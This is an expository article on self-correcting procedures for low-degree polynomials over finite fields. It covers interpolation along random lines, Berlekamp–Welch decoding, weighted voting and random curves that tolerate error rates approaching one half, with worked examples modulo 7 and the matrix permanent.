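# Error tolerance of polynomial self-correctors: the one-half limit and list decoding beyond it

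## What is a self-corrector, and what does its error tolerance measure?

A self-corrector is a randomised procedure that computes a function correctly on every input by running a program that is correct on only most inputs. Its error tolerance is the largest fraction of inputs on which the program can be wrong while the self-corrector still works. In theoretical computer science, the subject links program testing, error-correcting codes and the study of average-case hardness. Researchers understand it best for low-degree polynomials over finite fields, where the simplest self-corrector tolerates fewer errors as the degree rises. Better ones tolerate error rates close to one half, and no procedure that returns a single guaranteed answer can tolerate more. Beyond one half, a procedure can still return a short list of candidates that includes the right one.

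Suppose a program P is meant to compute a function f. Proving P correct is often harder than writing it, and nobody can check every input when there are billions of them. In *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994) proposed testing P on random inputs to establish that it is right on most of them, then using a separate procedure, the self-corrector, to extract the right value at the input that matters. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) defines a procedure C as an ε-self-corrector for f if, for every program P that errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs, every input x and every β > 0, C returns f(x) with probability at least 1 − β. The user chooses β. The probability is over C's random choices, so the guarantee holds for each input separately, wherever P's errors lie.

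Warmbrand's simplest example is the remainder of x on division by a fixed number R. Suppose P is wrong on one input in five. To find the remainder of x, the self-corrector draws a random number x₁, sets x₂ = x − x₁, runs P on both, and adds the two answers modulo R. (The numbers wrap around at some large multiple of R, which leaves remainders unchanged.) Whatever x is, x₁ and x₂ are each random inputs when considered separately, so each answer is wrong with probability one fifth, and the sum is right with probability at least three fifths. After many repetitions with fresh random numbers, the most common sum is almost certainly right, even if P is wrong at x itself.

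This trick requires a function f that satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Most functions lack this property, but polynomials have a weaker regularity that serves the same purpose.

### Polynomials over a finite field

A finite field is a set of q numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero. The standard example is arithmetic modulo a prime, where one keeps only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 + 4 is 2, and 3 · 5 is 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5. Division can fail when the modulus is not prime. Modulo 6, no number times 2 gives 1, so one cannot divide by 2. Rao (2024), in *Lecture 17*, uses Euclid's algorithm to show that a prime modulus allows division by every number except zero.

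The function f to be computed is a polynomial in m variables over such a field, with total degree at most d. The total degree is the largest number of variables, counted with repetition, multiplied together in any term. An input x is a list of m field elements, so there are qᵐ inputs. The program P is wrong on a fraction ε of them, called the error rate, and we don't know which ones. P always gives the same answer to the same input, so running it again on x does not correct an error.

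The running example is the permanent of an n × n matrix. To compute it, choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the n chosen entries, and add up the products over all n! ways of choosing:

per(A) = Σ A[1, π(1)] · A[2, π(2)] · … · A[n, π(n)], where π runs over all orderings of 1, …, n.

The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has permanent 1 · 4 + 2 · 3 = 10, which is 3 modulo 7. Its determinant has the same two products with a minus sign between them. The determinant is easy to compute for large matrices, but the permanent is notoriously hard, as Ghasemi, Gross and Kopparty (2025) recall in *Permanental Rank versus Determinantal Rank of Random Matrices over Finite Fields*. If the rows stand for workers, the columns for jobs, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, then the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job.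 Each product in the permanent of an n × n matrix contains exactly n entries, so the permanent is a polynomial of degree n in n² variables. For example, a 100 × 100 permanent has degree only 100 in 10,000 variables.

Self-correction of polynomials relies on the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most d over a field of q elements, with d below q, agree on at most a fraction d/q of all inputs. In one variable, their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, so it has at most d roots among the q field elements. For several variables, we can divide the space of inputs into parallel lines, in a direction along which the highest-degree part of the difference does not vanish. On each line, the difference is then a nonzero polynomial in one variable, with at most d roots among the line's q points. The difference therefore vanishes on at most a fraction d/q of the whole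 space. Trevisan (2004) states this fact in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* under its usual name, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma.

Two different polynomials therefore disagree on at least a fraction 1 − d/q of inputs. The smallest such fraction, called the relative distance, is exactly 1 − d/q, because the product (x₁ − 1)(x₁ − 2)…(x₁ − d) agrees with the zero polynomial on exactly a fraction d/q of inputs. For example, if d = 100 and q is the prime 10,007, two different polynomials of degree 100 agree on at most 1% of inputs. If P has an error rate of 10%, it agrees with f on 90% of inputs. Any other polynomial can match P only on the 10% where P is wrong and the 1% or less where that polynomial equals f, so on at most 11% of inputs. P therefore determines f uniquely despite its errors, but the difficulty is to find f(x) without looking at all qᵐ inputs.

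### Correcting along a random line

The simplest self-corrector looks at a single line through the input. Zhao (2007), in *Complexity of Computation Lecture 16*, sets it out for any polynomial of small enough degree. Given x:

1. Draw r uniformly at random from all lists of m field elements. The points x + t·r, as t runs through the field, form a line that passes through x at t = 0.
2. Query P at d + 1 points of this line with t different from zero, say t = 1, 2, …, d + 1.
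3. Find the polynomial h in one variable, of degree at most d, that takes the d + 1 answers as its values at those t. There is exactly one; finding it is called interpolation.
4. Return h(0).

This works because f(x + t·r) is a polynomial in t of degree at most d. On the line, each variable of f is a linear expression in t, and no term multiplies more than d of them. The values of such a polynomial at d + 1 points determine it everywhere. If P is right at all the queried points, then h(t) = f(x + t·r), so h(0) = f(x).

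The permanent of the matrix above, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), can be computed modulo 7 using a random matrix r with rows (2, 1) and (5, 3). The degree is 2, so three queries to P suffice, none of them on the original matrix. At t = 1 the line passes through the matrix with rows (3, 3) and (1, 0), whose permanent is 3. The permanents at t = 2 and t = 3 are 4 and 6. Interpolating from these three values gives h(0) = 3h(1) − 3h(2) + h(3) = 9 − 12 + 6 = 3, the correct permanent.

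Suppose that P returns 5 instead of 4 at t = 2. The formula then gives 9 − 15 + 6 = 0, which is wrong. The mistake cannot be detected from the answers 3, 5, 6 alone, because any three values lie on some polynomial of degree at most 2. A single wrong answer always makes the result wrong, because every coefficient in the interpolation formula is nonzero. The analysis therefore has to bound the chance that at least one of the d + 1 answers is wrong.

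For a fixed x and a fixed nonzero t, the point x + t·r is uniformly random, because all choices of r are equally likely and each point y arises from exactly one r, namely (y − x)/t. This step uses division in the field and fails at t = 0, where the query is always x. Each query with nonzero t therefore lands on an error of P with probability exactly ε, even if someone placed the errors with x in mind. The queries all lie on one line, so they are not independent, but the probability that at least one answer is wrong is still at most the sum of the individual probabilities, (d + 1)ε.

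If ε is at most 1/(3(d + 1)), this probability is at most 1/3, so a single round returns f(x) with probability at least 2/3. This tolerance is usually associated with Richard Lipton's work on the permanent. Feigenbaum and Fortnow show in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* that if one round succeeds with probability at least 3/4, taking the most common answer from 24k rounds reduces the chance of failure to at most 2⁻ᵏ. If one round succeeds with probability 2/3, about 250 rounds bring the chance of failure below one in a million.

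For d = 100, each round makes 101 queries, and P may be wrong on at most 1/303 of inputs, or about 0.33%. The field must have at least d + 2 elements, here 102, so that there are d + 1 nonzero values of t. A larger field does not increase this corrector's tolerance, and the number of variables does not affect it.

Feigenbaum and Fortnow trace the construction to Donald Beaver and Joan Feigenbaum, who wanted to hide a question from the machines that answer it. Each of d + 1 separate machines receives one point of the line, which on its own is uniformly random and reveals nothing about x. Lipton later restated the construction for polynomials, pointed out that it covers the permanent, and applied it to program testing.

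### What the guarantee is worth

A program that is right on 99.9% of inputs can still be wrong on every input a user cares about, because the figure describes a random input and few people want the answer to a random input. For example, a program might compute the permanent of 2 × 2 matrices over the integers modulo 7. There are 2,401 such matrices, and only 16 of them contain nothing but zeros and ones. If the program were wrong on just those 16, its error rate would be only 0.67%, but anyone using it to count job assignments would get a wrong answer every time. This permanent is a polynomial of degree 2, for which the line corrector tolerates an error rate of one ninth, about 11%. The corrector can therefore recover the right permanent for each of the 16 matrices from the program's answers on other matrices. It can still err because of its own random draws, but the user can make that risk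 as small as desired by running more rounds.

The overhead is modest because, besides calling P, the corrector only does arithmetic on the answers. It never needs an independent way to compute f, and it works unchanged with any other program for f whose error rate is low enough. Someone must still establish that the error rate is low enough. For the permanent, *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) showed that a companion procedure, called a self-tester, can do this.

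Complexity theorists care about this argument because of its contrapositive. If no fast randomised procedure computes f on every input, then every fast program must fail on more than a fraction 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, because the corrector would otherwise turn it into such a procedure. The average-case hardness results for the permanent rely on this step from worst-case to average-case hardness. With a corrector that tolerates more errors, the same argument shows that fast programs fail on a larger fraction of inputs.

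The tolerance falls as the degree rises, from 3% at degree 10 to 0.33% at degree 100 and 0.033% at degree 1,000. A polynomial of higher degree takes more values to determine, and interpolation needs all of them to be right. The factor 3 in the formula could be any constant above 2, because a majority vote works whenever a round succeeds more than half the time. The factor d + 1 is inherent in the method. With d = 100 and errors scattered at random over 1% of inputs, a round has about one wrong answer on average, and only 36% of rounds have none.

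The line corrector tolerates few errors because it queries exactly as many points as interpolation requires, which leaves no spare values to detect a wrong one. The polynomials themselves are not the limitation. At degree 100 over the field with 10,007 elements, two candidates for f differ on at least 99% of inputs, yet the line corrector tolerates an error rate of only a third of one percent. A line over that field has 10,006 points other than x, and a corrector that queries several hundred of them can use a decoding method such as Berlekamp–Welch, which finds the polynomial even when some of the values are wrong.

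## How does Berlekamp–Welch decoding find a polynomial when some values are wrong?

Along a line through x, the target f becomes a polynomial p in one variable, of degree at most d. The corrector has values y₁, …, yₖ at k distinct field elements t₁, …, tₖ, and p(tᵢ) = yᵢ at all but at most e of these points. It is given d and e, but not which values are wrong. It must find p and then output p(0).

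Engineers faced this problem long before anyone studied self-correctors. A Reed–Solomon code transmits a message as the values of a polynomial at more points than its degree requires, and the receiver must recover the polynomial after noise changes some of the values. Sudan and Jung (2004), in *Lecture 6*, trace efficient decoders to 1960, when Peterson gave one for a closely related family of codes. Welch and Berlekamp presented a different method in *Error correction for algebraic block codes*, a patent of December 1986, along with a working system for 34-track magnetic tape. The patent's version is hard to recognise in today's textbooks, and lecture notes from the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research (TIFR, 2022) credit the modern form to a 1992 reinterpretation by Gemmell and Sudan.

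### How many points the problem needs

Take d = 1, so p is a straight line, and work modulo 7. Suppose the values at t = 1, 2, 3 are 3, 5, 4, and one of them is wrong. The line 2t + 1 passes through the first two points, 4t + 6 through the first and third, and 6t through the second and third. Each line misses exactly one value, so any of them could be p, and p(0) could be 1, 6 or 0.

A fourth point determines which line is p. At t = 4 the three lines take the values 2, 1 and 3. If the fourth value is 2, and at most one of the four values is wrong, then p must be 2t + 1, because each of the other two lines disagrees with two of the values.

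The same counting works in general. Suppose two polynomials of degree at most d each miss at most e of the k values. Set aside every point where either of them misses, which removes at most 2e points. At the remaining k − 2e points both polynomials equal yᵢ, so they equal each other. If k − 2e is at least d + 1, they agree at more than d points and are therefore the same polynomial. The condition for a unique answer is

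k ≥ d + 2e + 1.

With one point fewer, the polynomial may not be unique. Two polynomials can both match the data at d of the d + 2e points, while only the first matches at e of the remaining points and only the second matches at the other e. Each polynomial then disagrees with the data at e points. In the three-point example, 2t + 1 and 4t + 6 agree at t = 1, and the data match the first line at t = 2 and the second at t = 3.

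Each wrong value therefore requires two extra points. If its position were known, one would be enough, because the decoder could drop that value and interpolate from the rest. UC Berkeley's *Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) makes the same comparison for messages, where protecting against e lost packets takes e additional packets and protecting against e corrupted packets takes 2e.

The condition guarantees that there is only one answer but gives no way to find it. *Error Correcting Codes* (Tate, 2026) describes a brute-force search that goes through every set of k − e points, fits a polynomial to d + 1 of them, and tests whether it also passes through the others. For d = 100, k = 301 and e = 100, there are about 6 · 10⁸¹ such sets. Picking 101 points at random is also impractical, because the chance that all their values are right is below one in 10¹⁷.

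### An equation that holds at the wrong points too

The method rests on a second unknown polynomial, the error locator. If the wrong values sit at the points a₁, a₂, and so on, then

E(t) = (t − a₁)(t − a₂)…

This polynomial has degree at most e, and among the k points it is zero exactly at those with wrong values. Nobody knows its coefficients yet, but it must satisfy

p(tᵢ)·E(tᵢ) = yᵢ·E(tᵢ) at every one of the k points.

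The two sides match where the value is right, because p(tᵢ) equals yᵢ. They also match where the value is wrong, because E(tᵢ) is zero and makes both sides zero. All k equations are therefore true, and we can write them down without knowing which values are wrong.

These equations are still hard to solve as they stand because they are quadratic, with the unknown coefficients of p multiplying the unknown coefficients of E. Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan (2013), in *Efficient Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes*, note that solving systems of quadratic equations is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known and most researchers expect none to exist.

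The way around this is to give the product its own name, N(t) = p(t)·E(t), and then to ignore the fact that it is a product. N is some polynomial of degree at most d + e with unknown coefficients, and the equations become

N(tᵢ) = yᵢ·E(tᵢ).

The tᵢ and yᵢ are known numbers, so each equation is linear in the coefficients of N and E. This trick, called linearisation, adds unknowns because N has e more coefficients than p. The extra points provide the additional equations needed. Guruswami and colleagues observe that finding E and N together takes only linear algebra, even though finding E alone is as hard as finding p.

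The full algorithm, for k ≥ d + 2e + 1, is as follows:

1. Write N as a polynomial of degree at most d + e and E as a polynomial of degree at most e, with unknown coefficients. There are d + 2e + 2 unknowns in all.
2. For each of the k points, write down the linear equation N(tᵢ) = yᵢ·E(tᵢ).
3. Solve the system by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time. Take any solution in which the coefficients are not all zero. If there is none, report failure.
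4. Divide N by E. If E is zero, if the division leaves a remainder, or if the quotient has degree above d, report failure.
5. Compare the quotient with the data. If it misses more than e values, report failure. Otherwise return it.

### A worked example modulo 7

Modulo 7, the line p(t) = 2t + 1 has the values 3, 5, 0, 2 at t = 1, 2, 3, 4. If the third value is changed to 4, the decoder receives 3, 5, 4, 2. Here d = 1, e = 1 and k = 4, which is exactly d + 2e + 1.

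Multiplying N and E by the same nonzero constant changes neither the equations nor the quotient, so the decoder can look for a solution with E(t) = t + b. Write N(t) = ut² + vt + w. The four equations, with all arithmetic modulo 7, are:

- at t = 1: u + v + w = 3(1 + b)
- at t = 2: 4u + 2v + w = 5(2 + b)
- at t = 3: 2u + 3v + w = 4(3 + b)
- at t = 4: 2u + 4v + w = 2(4 + b)

Subtracting the third equation from the fourth gives v = 3 + 5b. Subtracting the first from the second gives 3u + v = 2b, and hence u = 6 + 6b. Subtracting the first from the third gives u + 2v = 2 + b. Substituting for u and v turns this last equation into 5 + 2b = 2 + b, so b = −3, which is 4 modulo 7. It follows that u = 2, v = 2 and w = 4. The solution is

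E(t) = t − 3 and N(t) = 2t² + 2t + 4.

All four equations hold:

| t | received value y | E(t) | y · E(t) | N(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 = 1 | 8 = 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 30 = 2 | 16 = 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 28 = 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 44 = 2 |

The first term of the quotient N/E is 2t. Subtracting 2t(t − 3) = 2t² + t modulo 7 from N leaves t + 4, which equals t − 3 modulo 7 and is therefore E itself. The quotient is p(t) = 2t + 1 with no remainder, so p(0) = 1. The root of E shows that the wrong value was at t = 3, where the correct value is p(3) = 0.

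### Why every solution gives the same quotient

Kumar and Ron-Zewi (2026) give a short proof in *Advances in List Decoding of Polynomial Codes* that the linearised system has no spurious solutions, even though linearisation drops the requirement that N be a multiple of E.

Suppose p disagrees with at most e of the values, and let N and E be any solution whose coefficients are not all zero. The polynomial N(t) − p(t)·E(t) has degree at most d + e. It is zero at every point with a correct value, because N(tᵢ) = yᵢ·E(tᵢ) = p(tᵢ)·E(tᵢ) there. At least k − e points have correct values, and k − e is at least d + e + 1. A nonzero polynomial cannot have more roots than its degree, so N − pE is the zero polynomial, and N = pE. E cannot be zero, because then N would also be zero and all the coefficients of the solution would be zero. Dividing N by E therefore gives p.

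A solution always exists, because the true error locator and its product with p satisfy the equations. The algorithm may find a different solution when there are fewer than e errors, because E then has more roots than it needs to mark the errors. If the decoder in the example had received the correct values 3, 5, 0, 2, then E could have been t − c for any of the seven numbers c, with N = (2t + 1)(t − c). The quotient N/E is 2t + 1 in every case.

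However, E has a root at every wrong point. At a wrong point tᵢ, substituting N = pE into N(tᵢ) = yᵢ·E(tᵢ) gives (p(tᵢ) − yᵢ)·E(tᵢ) = 0. The first factor is nonzero, so E(tᵢ) must be zero. The decoder therefore doesn't need the exact number of wrong values. It can set e to the largest whole number that the condition allows, (k − d − 1)/2 rounded down.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Berlekamp-Welch Algorithm* gives a geometric picture of the same argument. It plots the data as points (tᵢ, yᵢ), and the equation E(t)·y − N(t) = 0 describes a curve through all of them. Because N = pE, the left side factors as E(t)·(y − p(t)), so the curve is the graph of p plus a vertical line at each root of E. Each wrong point lies on one of these vertical lines, whatever its value yᵢ.

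### Running time and capacity

Gaussian elimination on k equations takes on the order of k³ field operations. For k = 301 that is about 27 million, which a computer can do easily, while the brute-force search has 6 · 10⁸¹ sets to try. *Decoding Reed Solomon Codes beyond the Error-Correction Diameter* (Sudan, 1997) notes that Berlekamp and Welch solved the equations much more efficiently than Gaussian elimination does. According to TIFR, the best current decoders run in nearly linear time, meaning k times a power of log k.

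The condition k ≥ d + 2e + 1 also determines how the tolerated share of wrong values grows with the number of points. For degree 100 it gives:

| Points queried (k) | Wrong values tolerated (e) | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 0% |
| 103 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 201 | 50 | 24.9% |
| 301 | 100 | 33.2% |
| 1,001 | 450 | 45.0% |
| 10,006 | 4,952 | 49.5% |

The first row is plain interpolation. The last row uses every point other than x on a line over the field with 10,007 elements. The share approaches one half as k grows but stays below it, because 2e is at most k − d − 1. These are percentages of the values the decoder receives. How often a program P produces that many wrong values in one round depends on how the corrector chooses its k points.

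### One error too many

If e + 1 values are wrong and k is exactly d + 2e + 1, only d + e points have right values. N − pE can then have a root at each of them without being the zero polynomial, and the proof no longer applies. The four-point example is small enough to show everything that can happen. Keep the true line 2t + 1 and the first three values 3, 5, 4, of which the third is wrong, and let the fourth value vary:

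| Fourth value | E(t) | N(t) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | t − 3 | 2t² + 2t + 4 | returns 2t + 1, correct |
| 1 | t − 2 | 4t² + 5t + 2 | returns 4t + 6, wrong |
| 3 | t − 1 | 6t² + t | returns 6t, wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 2t² + 3t + 5 | failure: the quotient has degree 2 |
| 4 | t | t² + 4t + 5 | failure: remainder 5 |
| 5 | t + 2 | 5t² + 3t + 1 | failure: remainder 1 |
| 6 | t + 1 | 3t² + 3 | failure: remainder 6 |

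When the fourth value is 3, the decoder returns the wrong line, 6t, and every check passes. The division leaves no remainder, and 6t matches three of the four values. E has its root at t = 1, so the decoder treats the value there as an error, although it is correct. The decoder then gives 0 instead of 1 as the answer at t = 0.

No algorithm that always corrects a single error can avoid this. The values 3, 5, 4, 3 also arise when the true line is 6t and only the first value is wrong, so the algorithm must return 6t for them, which is incorrect when the true line is 2t + 1.

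McEliece and Swanson (1985), in *On the Decoder Error Probability for Reed-Solomon Codes*, distinguish decoder failure, when the decoder finds no polynomial, from decoder error, when it finds the wrong one. A self-corrector can discard a round that ends in failure and draw a new line, but a round that ends in error adds a vote for a wrong answer.

In the four-point example, one third of the ways to get two values wrong lead to decoder error. This proportion falls steeply as e grows. McEliece and Swanson studied codes that use all q − 1 nonzero field elements as points, on channels where all error patterns of the same size are equally likely. They proved that the chance of decoder error is below 1/e! when more than e values are wrong. The code on the Voyager spacecraft had 255 values, a polynomial of degree at most 222, and e = 16, which meets the condition k ≥ d + 2e + 1 with equality. For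 that code, the chance that a word with more than 16 errors decoded to a wrong polynomial was below 3 · 10⁻¹⁴.

That reassurance depends on the errors being random. A faulty program's wrong answers can all lie on a different low-degree polynomial. If enough of the k values lie on that polynomial, the decoder returns it every time, just as it returned 6t.

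## How do random lines reach one quarter, and random curves one half?

A corrector that uses Berlekamp–Welch decoding tolerates wrong answers on up to a little less than half of the points it queries on a line. But the error rate ε is an average over all inputs, so a program that is wrong on 20% of inputs might be wrong on 60% of the points of some lines through x and on none of the points of the others. The error rate the corrector can tolerate therefore depends on how often a random line through x has many more errors than average.

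### Decoding on a random line

The improved line corrector draws a random line x + t·r as before, but queries P at k nonzero values of t, where k is well above d + 1. It then runs Berlekamp–Welch decoding on the answers, with e = (k − d − 1)/2, rounded down. The round returns p(0) if the decoder finds a polynomial p, and nothing if it finds none. A round can fail to return f(x) only if at least e + 1 of the k answers are wrong.

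Each query lands on an error with probability ε, so a round has at most εk wrong answers on average. Markov's inequality turns this average into a bound on the bad cases. It states that a quantity that is never negative reaches a value a with probability at most its average divided by a. For example, if more than half of all lines had at least 20 wrong answers, those lines alone would push the average above 10. A round therefore fails with probability at most

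εk/(e + 1) ≤ 2εk/(k − d),

because e + 1 is at least (k − d)/2. This is below one half, so that the most common answer over many rounds is almost surely f(x), whenever

ε < ¼ · (1 − d/k).

For degree 100, the corrector tolerates an error rate just below 16.7% with 300 queries per round, 22.5% with 1,001 queries and 24.75% with 10,006 queries. Interpolation from 101 points, judged by the same majority criterion, tolerates only 0.5%. The corrector's tolerance depends on the degree d and the number of queries k only through d/k, so it approaches one quarter for any degree if the field is large enough to allow enough queries.

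Trevisan credits this corrector to *Self-Testing/Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues, 1991), which also extended self-correction to polynomials over the rational numbers and over noncommutative rings. Trevisan's version makes 3d queries, so the decoder can handle up to d − 1 wrong answers. If ε is below 1/12, a round has fewer than d/4 wrong answers on average, and by Markov's inequality it succeeds with probability at least 3/4. At degree 100, this gives a tolerance of 8.3% with 300 queries. That is half the figure above for the same number of queries, because Trevisan requires each round to succeed with probability 3/4, while a majority vote needs only slightly more than 1/2.

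Kumar and Ron-Zewi instead query the whole line, including x, and require a success probability of 3/4, which gives a tolerance of one eighth of the relative distance, minus 1/q. In *Locally Decodable Codes*, Yekhanin queries the q − 1 points other than x and obtains a tolerance close to one quarter.

In a small field the improvement is modest. For the permanent of 2 × 2 matrices modulo 7, the degree is 2 and a line has only six points besides x. With five queries, the decoder can correct one wrong answer, and εk/(e + 1) is below one half when ε is below 1/5. Plain interpolation from three points tolerates error rates below 1/6 by the same criterion. A sixth query would lower the tolerance to 1/6 again, because it adds another chance of an error without letting the decoder correct a second one.

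### A program that defeats the line corrector

A simple example shows that the corrector fails beyond a quarter of the relative distance, so the limit is not just a result of using Markov's inequality, which is often wasteful, in the proof. Kumar and Ron-Zewi note only that the inequality gives nothing useful beyond this limit.

Suppose f has degree 100 and at least two variables, over the field with 10,007 elements. Any two lines through a fixed input x meet only at x, so these lines divide all the other inputs into groups of 10,006. On 51% of the lines, P returns f + 1 instead of f at 5,103 of the 10,006 points other than x, which is 51% of them. P is correct everywhere else, so its error rate is 51% of 51%, or about 26%.

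Suppose the corrector queries all 10,006 points on its line. If the line is one of the chosen ones, the polynomial p + 1 agrees with 5,103 of the answers and disagrees with 4,903. The decoder accepts a polynomial that disagrees with up to 4,952 answers, so it returns p + 1, and the round's answer is f(x) + 1. This happens in 51% of rounds, so adding rounds makes f(x) + 1 more likely to win the vote.

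The attack needs slightly fewer errors than this. Corrupting 5,054 points on each of just over half the lines is enough, which is about 25.3% of all inputs. The corrector is guaranteed to work below 24.75%, so the guarantee is nearly exact, and the gap closes as the field grows.

The failure depends partly on the corrector giving every line an equal vote. On a corrupted line, the wrong polynomial fits only slightly better than the right one, whereas on a clean line the right polynomial fits perfectly. The corrector can instead weight each answer by k − d − 2s, where s is the number of values the returned polynomial misses. In the example, a clean line then counts for 9,906 and a corrupted one for only 100, so f(x) wins easily.

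This weighting works for any arrangement of errors, up to an error rate of (1 − d/k)/2. Consider a line with E wrong answers:

- If the decoder returns the right polynomial, it misses E values, so its answer has weight k − d − 2E.
- If the decoder returns a wrong polynomial, that polynomial agrees with the right one at no more than d points, so it misses at least k − d − E values. Its weight is at most 2E − (k − d).
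- If the decoder reports failure, the round adds no weight, and E is at least (k − d)/2.

In all three cases, the weight for f(x) minus the weight against it is at least k − d − 2E. On average, this difference is at least k − d − 2εk, which is positive for ε below (1 − d/k)/2. Lines can therefore approach one half if their votes are weighted, and the limit of one quarter applies only when every line has an equal vote. Trevisan describes a similar improvement for codes that encode a message in two layers. Decoding each layer separately corrects errors up to about a quarter of the product of the two layers' distances, and a more sophisticated decoder that Forney published in 1966 corrects up to about half.

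Gemmell and Sudan had found another way to approach one half in *Highly resilient correctors for polynomials* (1992). They replaced the line with a curve, so that a single round is reliable and an ordinary majority vote suffices.

### Why a line gathers errors and a curve does not

The attack succeeds because the direction r is the only random choice in a line through a fixed x. A single point x + t·r with known t determines r and therefore the whole line, so if one query falls on a corrupted line, all the others do too.

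When a line's starting point is also random, any two points on the line are independent of each other, as Kumar and Ron-Zewi observe, so the number of errors on it is rarely far from the average. This limits how many inputs an attack can affect. With an error rate of 26%, degree 100 and 10,006 queries, Chebyshev's inequality, explained below, implies that at most 0.07% of inputs x have too many errors on more than half of the lines through x. The line corrector therefore still works on more than 99.9% of inputs, but a self-corrector has to work on all of them.

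A second random direction protects every x in this way. The curve corrector draws r₁ and r₂ independently and uniformly, and queries P at points of the form

x + t·r₁ + t²·r₂, with t different from zero.

The curve passes through x at t = 0. Its other points are pairwise independent, meaning that for any two different nonzero values s and u of t, every pair of positions for the two points is equally likely. To prove this, choose any inputs y and z and ask which directions put the curve at y when t = s and at z when t = u. The two conditions are

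s·r₁ + s²·r₂ = y − x and u·r₁ + u²·r₂ = z − x.

Dividing the first equation by s and the second by u turns their left sides into r₁ + s·r₂ and r₁ + u·r₂. Subtracting the first from the second leaves (u − s)·r₂. Since u and s differ, we can divide by u − s to find r₂, and then r₁ follows. Each pair (y, z) therefore comes from exactly one pair (r₁, r₂), and all pairs (r₁, r₂) are equally likely.

For example, take one variable with x = 3, and work modulo 7. The curve passes through 5 at t = 1 and through 1 at t = 2 only if r₁ = 5 and r₂ = 4. Each of the 49 choices of the two directions gives a different one of the 49 possible pairs of points.

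The attack on lines no longer works, because knowing where one query lands gives no information about where any other single query lands. So whatever pattern the errors form, whether one query hits an error is independent of whether any other single query does.

The cost is a higher degree. Each variable is now a quadratic expression in t, and no term of f multiplies more than d variables, so f has degree up to 2d along the curve. The decoder needs k ≥ 2d + 2e + 1 and can correct

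e = (k − 2d − 1)/2 wrong answers, rounded down.

For large k, the decoder tolerates almost as many wrong answers on a curve as on a line. With d = 100 and k = 10,006, it tolerates 4,902 on a curve and 4,952 on a line.

### How many queries the curve needs

Let Z be the number of wrong answers in a round. If ε is P's exact error rate, the average of Z is εk. The variance of a random quantity is the average of its squared distance from its average. For a single query, which is wrong with probability ε, the variance is ε(1 − ε), which is at most 1/4. The variances of pairwise independent quantities add, so the variance of Z is kε(1 − ε), which is at most k/4.

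Chebyshev's inequality states that a random quantity is at least a away from its average with probability at most its variance divided by a². Markov's inequality uses only the average, so it cannot rule out all the errors falling on half of the lines. Chebyshev's inequality also uses the variance, which is small enough here to rule that out.

Write ε = 1/2 − δ, so that δ measures how far the error rate is below one half. A round can fail only if Z exceeds (k − 2d − 1)/2, which is more than its average by

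δk − (2d + 1)/2.

If k is at least (2d + 1)/δ, the second term is at most half of the first, so Z has to exceed its average by more than δk/2. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most

(k/4)/(δk/2)² = 1/(δ²k).

If k is also at least 4/δ², this is at most 1/4. So if k meets both conditions, one round of the curve corrector returns f(x) with probability at least 3/4. The field must have more than k elements, because each query uses a different nonzero value of t.

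Suppose f has degree 10 and P is wrong on 40% of inputs, so δ is 0.1. The two conditions require at least 210 and at least 400 queries, so take k = 400. The field with 401 elements is just large enough. A round has 160 wrong answers on average, and the decoder can correct 189. It fails only if at least 190 answers are wrong, 30 more than the average. The variance is 400 · 0.4 · 0.6 = 96, so it fails with probability at most 96/30², or about 11%.

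On a line, the decoder could correct slightly more wrong answers, 194 out of 400, but Markov's inequality would only bound the probability of failure by 82%. An attack like the one above can make failure nearly that likely. If it corrupts 206 points on each of 77% of the lines through x, P stays within its 40% error rate and the line corrector returns f(x) + 1 in 77% of rounds.

### Repeating the round

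A failure probability of 11% is too high for most purposes. As with plain interpolation, a majority vote over several rounds lowers it, because the vote returns f(x) whenever more than half of the rounds succeed. In the example, the probability of a wrong result falls to about 3% with three rounds, about 0.04% with eleven, and below one in a million with 23, which take 9,200 queries in total.

Repetition works for any failure probability below one half, but it takes many more rounds as the probability approaches that value. Suppose P has an error rate of 24%, the polynomial has degree 100, and the field has 10,007 elements. Even with 10,006 queries per round, the line corrector's failure probability may be as high as 48.5%, so guaranteeing an error probability below one in a million would take about 30,000 rounds. A single curve with 774 queries fails less than 2% of the time. The curve corrector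 is the better choice even at some error rates where the line corrector works.

The curve needs more queries as the error rate approaches one half. At degree 10, it takes 400 queries per round at an error rate of 40%, 1,600 at 45%, and 40,000 at 49%. The condition k ≥ (2d + 1)/δ matters more at higher degrees. At degree 100, an error rate of 40% takes 2,010 queries, about 20 for each unit of degree.

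A fixed field also limits the tolerance, since k cannot exceed q − 1. Kumar and Ron-Zewi give the limit for the curve as roughly the relative distance minus one half, which is 1/2 − d/q. The unique-decoding radius, half the relative distance, is 1/2 − d/(2q). For degree 100 and 10,007 elements, these are 49.0% and 49.5%. The curve's limit is lower because the curve doubles the degree, and random variation in the number of errors reduces the tolerance a little further. Over the field with seven elements, the curve corrector is useless for the 2 × 2 permanent. The degree along the curve is 4, so interpolation alone takes five of the six available points, and the remaining one is not enough to correct a single error.

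Adding a term t³·r₃ to the curve would make any three points independent, but it would raise the degree of the polynomial along the curve to 3d. Chebyshev's inequality requires only pairwise independence, and repeating the procedure reduces the failure probability without raising the degree.

Goldreich, Rubinfeld and Sudan, in *Learning Polynomials with Queries*, summarise how the tolerated error rose from a fraction proportional to 1/d to almost 1/4, and then to almost 1/2. The last two results require d to be small compared with q. Each improvement also strengthened the average-case hardness results for the permanent. If the field is large enough, the curve corrector raises the share of matrices on which every fast program must fail from 1/(3(n + 1)) to 40%, or to any other fixed share below one half.

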